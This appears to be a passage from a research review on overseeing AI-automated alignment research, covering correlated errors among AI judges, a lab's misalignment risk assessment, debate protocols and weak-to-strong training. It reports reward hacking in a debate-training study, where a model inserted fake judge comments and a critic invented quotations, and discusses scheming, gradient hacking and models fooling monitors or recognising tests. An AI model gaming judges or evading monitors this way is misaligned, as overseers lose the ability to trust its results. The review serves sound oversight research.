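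- The methods. Papers can share a benchmark, a way of reading a model's internals or a theory. For example, all ten papers might assume that a model's behaviour comes from a character it learned to play during training. If that theory is wrong about the new model, all ten are unreliable.

A laboratory that deals with one source of shared error still has the others. For example, it could give the work to agents from five companies, but if they all used the same honesty benchmark, a flaw in the benchmark would affect all their results.

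Some overlaps between papers are obvious, such as a shared technique, but comparing papers two at a time can miss others. Suppose you toss two fair coins. Paper A is wrong if the first lands heads, paper B is wrong if the second lands heads, and paper C is wrong if the coins land differently. Each paper is wrong half the time, and learning that one is wrong doesn't change the chance that either of the others is. Yet whenever any paper is wrong, exactly two are, so the majority is wrong three quarters of the time. If the three papers were fully independent, the majority would be wrong only half the time.

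An assessment based on 300 findings has 44,850 pairs to compare, not counting larger groups. The overlaps between findings can also change from one model to the next. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model learns to influence its own training. If a new model could do this, papers that had reasonably ruled it out for earlier models would all become unreliable at once.

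### How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured the overlap between AI systems' errors, mostly on questions with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice results. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. In the collection covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, covering 349 models and 12,032 questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

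Two models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or when both were more accurate. Models from different companies could still make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. If two models with the same accuracy match on 91%, they score 0.5, because 91% is halfway from 82% to 100%. The full measure also counts two different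 wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

The team divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explains little of this trend. If good models made similar mistakes because they miss only the hardest questions, where all models tend to make the same mistakes, similarity would be much higher on harder questions, but it was only slightly higher.

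An AI judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will mark the wrong answer as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. All nine judges gave higher ratings to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

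Later studies have expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among its nine AI judges, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1 / 0.39 ≈ 2.6 votes.

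Two papers made the same calculation for other panels: *SynthAVE* (2026), which studied product labels for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which used comparisons between pairs of answers.

| Panel | Judges | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, leading commercial models | 6 | 1.9 |
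| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the same six with five open models added | 11 | 3.8 |

The evidence is less clear on whether using several companies' models helps. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, so mixing families helped. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Adding the less accurate open models doubled the number of independent votes, but greater independence did not always make the majority more accurate. A laboratory may therefore have to trade some of its judges' accuracy for less correlated errors.

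A vote can still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members. But in *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 answered correctly, but nobody could have told which one without an answer key.

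These figures come from quizzes and labelling tasks, so they may not carry over to research. Kim and colleagues' third dataset is closer to a fuzzy task. In it, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and the researchers compared a sample of the ratings with their own. The models' ratings tended to differ from the human ones in the same direction. But suitability is partly a matter of opinion, so the models may have shared a mistake or agreed on something the human raters missed.

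The figures also don't confirm Bowkis and colleagues' expectation that AI systems share more errors than people do, because none of these measurements includes a matching group of human experts. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did, but that work compared ideas rather than errors.

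A low average correlation can be misleading too. In the ten-paper example, the correlation between any two papers' verdicts on scheming models is only about 0.07. The formula for the equivalent number of independent votes counts the ten papers as six, which would put the risk at about 0.4%. The true risk is 2.5%. The formula underestimates it because it averages over many ordinary cases, while the danger comes from one uncommon case in which every paper fails.

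### Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The model's system card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the previous month, for the reasons. That report focuses on an earlier model, Mythos 5, and on one it calls Model 2.

The report argues for eight claims. Some concern what a misaligned model could do, and others concern whether safeguards would stop it. The claim closest to scheming is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, meaning a serious fault that affects the model's behaviour generally and that nobody has noticed. Four narrower claims support it:

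| Evidence | How likely such a fault is, given this evidence |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training processes | Somewhat unlikely |
| The specific training that these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

The combined strength of the four lines of evidence depends on how much they overlap. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Anthropic's, that "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and each line of evidence alone would move someone from 50% to its figure. If the four are independent, together they lower the risk to about 1.8%, which can fairly be called "very unlikely". If they all carry the same information, the risk stays at 20%, which is too high for that description.

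Some of the limitations Anthropic lists affect more than one line of evidence, like the shared assumption in the ten papers. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken both the alignment assessment and whatever Anthropic learned from testing earlier models. A model's abilities and tendencies might also change suddenly with scale, which would make experience with earlier models less relevant.

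The number of tests in the alignment assessment can also make the evidence seem greater than it is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated audit with thousands of simulated scenarios as the company's most comprehensive alignment test, and reports that Opus 5.5 got the best score so far. As in the Petri audits, a language model judges the conversations, so any kind of misbehaviour the judge consistently overlooks will go unnoticed in every scenario.

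The *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude may well find gaps in the argument, but it probably shares some blind spots with the Claude models under assessment. METR (2026), an outside non-profit that measures AI capabilities, also examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment, so its results can't confirm that part of Anthropic's verdict.

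Anthropic's verdicts also build on one another. In July, the system card for Claude Opus 5 supported its conclusion partly by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as posing very low alignment risk. Comparing a new model with a similar one saves a lot of work, but any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to the new assessment. By September, Anthropic had raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incident disclosures. Incidents are valuable evidence because they can expose a fault that every test missed.

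Anthropic's case rests partly on safeguards that can work even if every alignment test was wrong, such as confining a model to a restricted computer environment. Monitoring is less independent of those tests, since a model that can fool testers may also fool the monitors. Consistent with this concern, Anthropic considers safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from known faults, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from an unknown fault that affects the model generally.

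### The exchange between Pfau and Leike

Pfau raised the problem of shared errors with Leike in early 2026, in a comment on *Alignment is not solved*. He is also optimistic that AI can speed up alignment research, but he thought Leike had focused on whether models could do fuzzy tasks well enough and neglected whether anyone would notice when the models failed in the same way.

Pfau argued that human science is trustworthy because different groups work independently, make different mistakes and criticise one another, so it doesn't require each scientist to have excellent judgement. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, the whole field could make the same mistake and nobody would be able to correct it.

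Leike agreed that this was a concern. He expected a period in which AI does more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results. If these reviewers noticed a shared error, they could change the models' instructions to avoid it. This should work well for errors people can recognise, and because every copy makes the same mistake, one new instruction can correct them all. Changing the instructions doesn't help with an error that the reviewers also make.

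Leike suggested in the post that models be asked to replicate the most interesting findings many times. Replication guards well against lucky results, which were common in the experiments with AI agents. But if the replications all rely on the same false assumption, each one is like another paper in the right-hand column of the table above.

Pfau's second point was that every task involves too many small judgement calls to check. Leike answered that most of them arguably matter little. Shared errors make this less reassuring, because a choice that hardly affects one study can matter a great deal if the same choice is made in hundreds of studies. For instance, if every agent discards conversations that end early, and a model tends to end a conversation when it is about to misbehave, all the studies will underestimate the same fault.

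Pfau also expects supervision to get worse. People have written many explanations of proofs and know what good code and clear graphs look like, so a model can learn from human examples how its checkable work relates to its fuzzier judgements. Once models do research beyond what people can do, there will be fewer such examples, and developers will rely more on people's preferences between answers, which Pfau considers much less reliable.

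Leike wasn't sure he had understood this objection. He replied that automating research at a human level doesn't require models to go far beyond human ability, and that Anthropic can collect examples from its own alignment researchers. He acknowledged that it's unclear how to go much further, but said working that out would be the automated researcher's job.

Pfau then clarified that he was more worried about models becoming good in ways people can't understand. New PhD students rely on explicit calculations and earlier work, while experienced researchers have a sense of what will be fruitful but find it hard to put into words. A model that produces many papers' worth of work in a week could develop this sense quickly. People would then have to either let it choose the direction of research without understanding its reasons or overrule it and lose much of the benefit.

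Leike's plan relies on people checking results while they still can, and Pfau doesn't deny that this would catch many errors. They disagree about the handover to the first automated researcher. Leike needs it to be good enough to solve the later problems. Pfau objects that the evidence for that would come from closely related models, and a mistake they share could make the automated researcher look better than it is.

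### What Bayesian networks can and cannot add

Engineers who must show that a complex system is safe also combine overlapping evidence. Bowkis and colleagues point to a 2020 proposal by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby to map the overlaps with a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain claims, with arrows from each claim to those it influences and a table of probabilities for each claim.

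For the ten papers, the network would have one circle for whether the model is scheming, one for whether the shared assumption is true, and one for each paper's report. Arrows would run from the first two circles to all ten reports. The laboratory would enter six numbers: the 20% chance of scheming, the 10% chance that the assumption is false, and the chance of a "safe" report in each of the four combinations (scheming or not, assumption true or false). A program would then calculate the 2.5%.

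To draw the network, the laboratory has to state the assumption once and give it a probability, which critics can then dispute. The network also shows which new evidence would be most useful. If a direct check of the assumption reduced its chance of being false from 10% to 2%, the estimated risk of scheming would fall from 2.5% to 0.5%. A hundred more papers like the existing ones would lower it only to 2.4%.

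But someone still has to supply the numbers, and the 10% is a rough judgement, not based on any experiment. A network also can't include an assumption that nobody has thought of. Suppose the ten papers rely on a second, unnoticed assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and its being false would have the same effect. After the laboratory has checked the first assumption, its network gives a risk of 0.5%, but the correct figure is about 1.7%. As a laboratory gets better at dealing with the problems it knows about, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from those it has missed.

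One way to make the network simpler is to use less evidence. No single experiment can settle whether a model is scheming, so some findings still have to be combined. A laboratory might ask an agent to select the most important papers, but it would then have to trust the agent's selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent carry out a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would see only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The accuracy of its predictions would show how well the new studies summarize the research. People could read the new studies properly, but a summary that led to accurate predictions would also reproduce any error the original conclusions shared.

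Bowkis and colleagues also propose having agents forecast groups of related events, to test whether they can combine overlapping evidence. Election forecasters face this problem when polls underestimate the same party in every region, and they find out within weeks whether they allowed for it. Researchers could score agents on many such forecasts and discard the agents that are regularly overconfident. They would still have to judge whether an agent that handles polling errors well can also recognise the assumptions that alignment papers share.

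## Debate and decomposition as aids to a weak judge

Nobody can check a safety assessment of 300 findings all at once, but a person may be able to check one finding, or one step within it. Several scalable oversight methods rely on decomposition, which means splitting a question too hard for the evaluator into smaller ones and using their answers to settle the original. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate, the best known of these methods. The developer trains two debaters to win, which gives each a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

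### A debate about an honesty test

Suppose Alice, an AI system that does research, reports that a new training method makes a model more honest. On a test of 1,000 questions, the model gave 750 honest answers before the training and 890 after it. A second AI system, Bob, thinks the method has failed. The judge is a person who has no time to read 1,000 answers.

1. The judge asks Alice what her claim depends on. She names three things: the automatic grader counted honest answers correctly, the test questions were not in the training data, and the questions are a fair guide to how the model treats users.
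2. Bob disputes the count. He says that the grader treats refusals as honest answers and that 150 of the 890 are refusals. That would leave 740 honest answers, fewer than before the training, when the model never refused.
3. Alice replies that only 10 of the 890 are refusals.
4. The judge asks both for the number of refusals in each block of 100 questions. Their totals differ, so they must disagree about at least one block. The judge picks such a block and repeats the request for each group of ten, then for each question.
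5. Alice and Bob now disagree about a single answer. The judge reads it, finds "I'd prefer not to discuss that", and rules for Bob.

The judge has read one answer out of 1,000. As in the earlier debate about a computation, a debater who reports the truth wins.

The judge would have had a harder job if Bob had disputed Alice's third point, that the questions are a fair guide to real conversations. Unlike a dispute over a count, this one can't be narrowed to a single answer that anyone can read. Bob might object that the questions are all short, Alice might reply that length makes no difference, and the judge would have to decide who is right.

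### When the judge can see the evidence

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer unopposed. Many early experiments used questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped in this setting. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and found weak effects or none.

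*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews these results and suggests that some of the earlier gains came from debaters quoting the hidden passage, which gave the judge more evidence but didn't necessarily make him better at checking arguments. A judge of alignment research is more often in the position Kenton and colleagues studied, since he can open the code and logs but may not be able to tell whether they support the claim.

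In 2025, Engels and colleagues measured how the success of oversight changes as the supervised system gets stronger. They compared four games, including debate and a search for backdoors in code, and used chess-style Elo ratings to measure the skill gap between the two sides. For a given gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate. In all four games, the success rate fell as the supervised system improved.

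Elasky and colleagues then tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all of which the judge could see. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The last column shows how much the judge's score changed compared with consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

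| Task | Debater, with share of problems it solves alone | Judge, with share it solves alone | Change in the judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 |

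In the three pairings with large gains, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program fails. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge approved, which fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points. The share of correct answers it rejected hardly changed. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. A laboratory might therefore get most of the gain from one independent critique. But these results come from only five pairings, and the three that improved were also the most capable, so the critic's advantage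 may not be the cause.

An adversarial format may also be wrong for the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to defeat each other. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

### People as judges

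In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten scientific and technical developments that few of them would know well. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

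Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. Groups whose members cast weighted votes did better, going from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Other participants read a debate and then answered a related question it had not covered. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues count this as evidence that the benefit extends to related questions, but their statistical test does not support this (p = 1.0).

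AI judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. When several similar models discussed a case, models in the minority abandoned a correct answer more often than they adopted one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

Human judges have weaknesses that a debater could learn to exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studied debates in which one side's case included a bias. Leaving aside the few judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies, judges chose the biased side in 119 of 188 cases. Awareness of the bias didn't seem to protect them, since 8 of the 13 judges who alluded to it still chose that side. Only 2 of the 8 judges who looked for inconsistencies did so. That group is very small, but a laboratory could easily test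 whether training judges to look for contradictions helps.

### Training a model against a critic

Debate faces a harder test when the judge's verdict is the reward in training, because the models then have thousands of chances to learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was right. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

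In one version, the model wrote a solution and the judge ruled on it. In the other, a second copy of the model criticised the solution before the ruling. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, the copy that wrote it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

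The gain of two percentage points is small, but the stability is valuable because a laboratory with no answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and therefore when to stop training.

The critic also learned to cheat. In early trials it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long criticisms. The researchers solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words or fewer, which also leaves little room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the author reply made the weakened judge more reliable, whereas Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals add nothing when the debaters are not being trained.

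Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Wells and colleagues found support for this in a similar experiment the same year, in which the solutions became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

Another result is more discouraging for research. A critic learned to identify wrong solutions accurately when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. A critic can therefore identify a piece of work as wrong and still fail to convince a weak judge.

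*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading laboratory using debate or any similar protocol in production.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the honesty debate, Bob knew which part of Alice's claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that an honest debater often doesn't know this. They had people debate physics questions in front of judges who reasoned well but knew little physics. A dishonest debater could often make an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, but neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

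Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A mathematical test shows that it has factors, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater arguing that it has none can pick a number X and claim first that RSA-2048 has no factor below X, and second that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without factoring the number.

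A debater can build such an argument for any false claim F:

1. Choose a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and whose truth neither debater can determine.
2. Assert both "A" and "if A is true, then F is true". Since F is false, exactly one of these is false.
3. Split each assertion in the same way, and continue.

After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 steps, and exactly one is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding it. The other 90% of the time, he sees 100 correct steps, just as he would if the whole argument were sound.

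The judge could reject any argument this long, but true conclusions sometimes need long arguments. A dishonest debater could then attack a sound argument by saying that it probably contains an error somewhere. In two of the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to rule correctly. They thought this was probably too much to expect.

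The RSA argument looks suspicious because an honest debater can explain that finding factors is hard, but the physics arguments had no such warning sign. Experts who have solved many similar problems may sense that an approach is wrong, but they can't turn that experience into steps a layperson can check. Pfau similarly worried that automated researchers may have a good sense of which ideas are promising but be unable to explain it.

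### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that an honest critic can win without finding the flaw in the opponent's argument.

1. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
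4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

For example, suppose Alice makes a false claim that requires 100 subclaims to be true. One of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob rejects the claim and gives every subclaim a 99% chance of being true. Alice has to say where he is wrong. If she picks a subclaim at random and says that 99% is too low, she gains one point 99 times out of 100 and loses 99 points the other time, so on average she gains nothing and Bob can win.

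Now suppose that the claim and all 100 subclaims are true. A dishonest Bob can reject the claim with the same probabilities. Each is only one percentage point too low, so Alice has almost no error to show. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects the claim in both.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore holds only if she can work out the true answers to her subclaims and find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of the subclaims shift slightly. An honest Bob can win on average against false claims without any stability assumption, using about as much computation as Alice.

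When stability fails, the protocol tends towards false rejections, which are usually safer than false acceptances. But a laboratory whose safety arguments were all unstable would never get its model approved, however safe the model was, and would have to stop or use a less cautious method.

The theorem also shows how easily people miss errors when they check a proof by reading it. The original version defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three other researchers found and fixed the mistake and are co-authors of the corrected version from July 2026.

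### Checking a few parts at random

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since designed a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes this version, in which Bob doesn't have to estimate any probabilities. He can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose one of her subclaims by a weighted random draw and continue the debate there.

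In one example, an AI agent has written a social science paper, and everyone agrees to accept one of its statistical assumptions if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds do. If the true share is half or less, she has misreported at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she cited as support. If Bob checks one of her cited papers at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of catching her. With ten random checks, his chance is at least 94%.

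If Alice had said that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one misreported paper could change the outcome, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he instead objects to the argument, and Alice has to find one that doesn't depend on every paper being reported correctly.

In a longer debate, Bob has to pick a false subclaim at every level. If he has a 1/4 chance at each of three levels, he catches a false claim at least once in 64 debates on average. He would need about 190 debates to catch it with 95% probability. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would take 99³, or about 970,000, human judgements.

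Li and colleagues guarantee this for each individual claim, while prover-estimator debate does so only on average. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only access to human judgement is through questions and answers.

### Parts that still require judgement

These guarantees depend on people answering the final question correctly. Bowkis and colleagues object that in alignment research the final question may be fuzzy. For example, a judge might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately faulty model is to whether the next model is scheming. Experts can disagree about this, and a wrong answer can invalidate every safety assessment that cites the experiment.

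A debate can also lead the judge to the right verdict on a narrow claim but mislead them about what that verdict means, a risk raised in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). In the honesty debate, Alice could concede every refusal and still describe the result as progress. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to let debaters dispute which answer the claims made so far support. This exposes the misleading impression, but the judge then has to rule on another fuzzy question.

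Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Whether easier parts are enough depends on how many of them the judge has to decide. Suppose a judge is right about a whole claim 70% of the time and about each of its five parts 90% of the time. If the debaters narrow the dispute to the one part that matters, his verdict is right 90% of the time. If he has to judge all five, his verdict is right only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time, assuming his errors are independent and any one of them makes the verdict wrong. To do better by judging all five parts than by judging the whole claim, he would need to be right about each part more than 93% of the time.

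Bowkis and colleagues call it an open question how often the parts of alignment research are easier to judge than the whole. The best evidence that they can be comes from programming, where a judge can check whether a program fails on a particular input. The evidence from research itself is less encouraging. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked leading models to choose between two designs for a machine learning experiment that were identical except for one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and their answers depended on which design they saw first.

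A debate about research would produce questions such as whether an experimental design is sound. Real designs have several interacting weaknesses and no flawless copy to compare them with. But the models in that test had no critic to point out the flaw. A judge who misses a flaw alone might recognise it once someone describes it, as people often do with bugs in code. Repeating the test with one critic that points out the flaw and another that objects to the sound design would show how much debate helps on this kind of question.

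### Answers that depend on one another

The last step is to put the parts back together. In the debate about refusals, this was trivial, because one false count was enough to decide the winner. An overall safety assessment combines probabilities from many findings that may all be wrong for the same reason, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing protocol handles this satisfactorily.

In the example of the published papers, Alice and Bob agreed before the debate that a majority of correct papers would settle the question, so Bob could challenge individual papers but not the rule. If all the papers rely on the same mistaken assumption about the data, he could check every one and still find each carefully done.

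Barnes and Christiano's partial answer was to have debaters give each probability assuming the earlier answers are true. If exactly one of two claims is false and nobody knows which, giving each a 50% chance of being true hides the connection between them. A debater can make it explicit by saying that the first has a 50% chance and that the second has no chance if the first is true. In a safety assessment, a debater could similarly say that an eighth "safe" result adds little if the first seven used the same benchmark. A judge could probably confirm that, so debate may help with overlaps that one of the debaters has noticed.

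Overlaps that neither debater has noticed are harder to address, and the choice of debaters can make them more likely. The guarantees require Bob to be about as capable as Alice. The simplest way to achieve this is to use two copies of the same model, as Carro and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues did, but copies tend to have the same blind spots. If Alice's argument depends on an assumption that her model never questions, Bob is unlikely to question it either, and the judge will never hear about it. A model from another company might question it, but it may also be weaker than Alice, and models from different companies share many errors too.

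## Training on easy tasks and relying on transfer to hard ones

Debate is meant to improve the judge. Another proposal is to keep the same judge and train an AI system only on work he can check, hoping that the skill carries over to work he can't. Researchers have tested two forms of this. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weak supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. In easy-to-hard training, it learns from correct labels, but only on easy examples.

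### The first weak-to-strong experiments

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. They measured how much of the performance gap the students recovered (PGR) on 22 yes-or-no language benchmarks, on chess puzzles, and on reward modelling, which here meant predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people had preferred.

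| Task | PGR with the supervisor's unmodified labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers (from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap) |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before |
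| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the conversations, without the preferences (10 to 20 points more) |

The students almost always did better than their supervisors, although the training only rewarded them for matching the supervisors' labels. This is probably because a large model has already learned much from its original training text. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, so training on the labels only has to draw out that knowledge.

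The confidence method allows the student's answer to outweigh its supervisor's label. For the largest students, the student's current answer is rounded to yes or no and ends up as three quarters of the training target, with the supervisor's label as the other quarter. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 80% and the student's rounded answer is "no", the target for "yes" is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, which trains the student towards "no". This helps if the student is right, but reinforces its mistake if it is wrong.

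The poor result on reward modelling matters most for alignment because developers use reward models to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without new methods. They could not explain why students did so much worse on this task than on the benchmarks.

### Why students ignore random errors and learn systematic ones

A student trained on flawed labels can end up better than its supervisor or just as bad, depending on the kind of errors in the labels. Suppose two supervisors label research reports as sound or flawed, and the set has equal numbers of short sound, short flawed, long sound and long flawed reports. Each supervisor labels about 75% of the reports correctly. One makes mistakes at random, while the other judges short reports perfectly but approves every long one.

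| Kind of report | Labelled "sound" by the random supervisor | Labelled "sound" by the systematic supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and short | 75% | 100% |
| Sound and long | 75% | 100% |
| Flawed and short | 25% | 0% |
| Flawed and long | 25% | 100% |

If the errors are random, a student that learns the most common label for each kind of report will be right about all four kinds. The most common label is correct about 90% of the time with five examples of a kind, and more than 99% of the time with 25. But a student of the systematic supervisor learns to approve flawed long reports, so its accuracy stays at 75% no matter how many examples it sees.

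Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions with simple classifiers. When the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, it hardly improved on the supervisor. When they replaced those errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a more extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's label into each question, so the student could trivially copy it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and with the confidence method it fell from around 0.8 to 0.05.

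A student that already has a good idea of what a flawed report looks like may apply that idea first and only later learn a systematic error, such as the exception for long reports. Burns and colleagues saw something similar when the gap between the models was large. Accuracy often rose, then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language benchmarks, stopping when accuracy peaked raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct answers.

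Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, which is encouraging, but the researchers warn that this may not hold when people are the supervisors. The students had never learned to imitate small language models. Future models will have read a great deal of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, so human errors could be much easier for them to copy.

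### Later work on flawed labels

Later research mostly supports the distinction between random and systematic errors. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on text containing both correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematical problems. A model that reproduced the frequencies in the text would have given the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59%. When the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule, models of every size gave the correct one less than 50%. Even random errors were filtered only weakly, and smaller models trained on the main dataset did not filter them.

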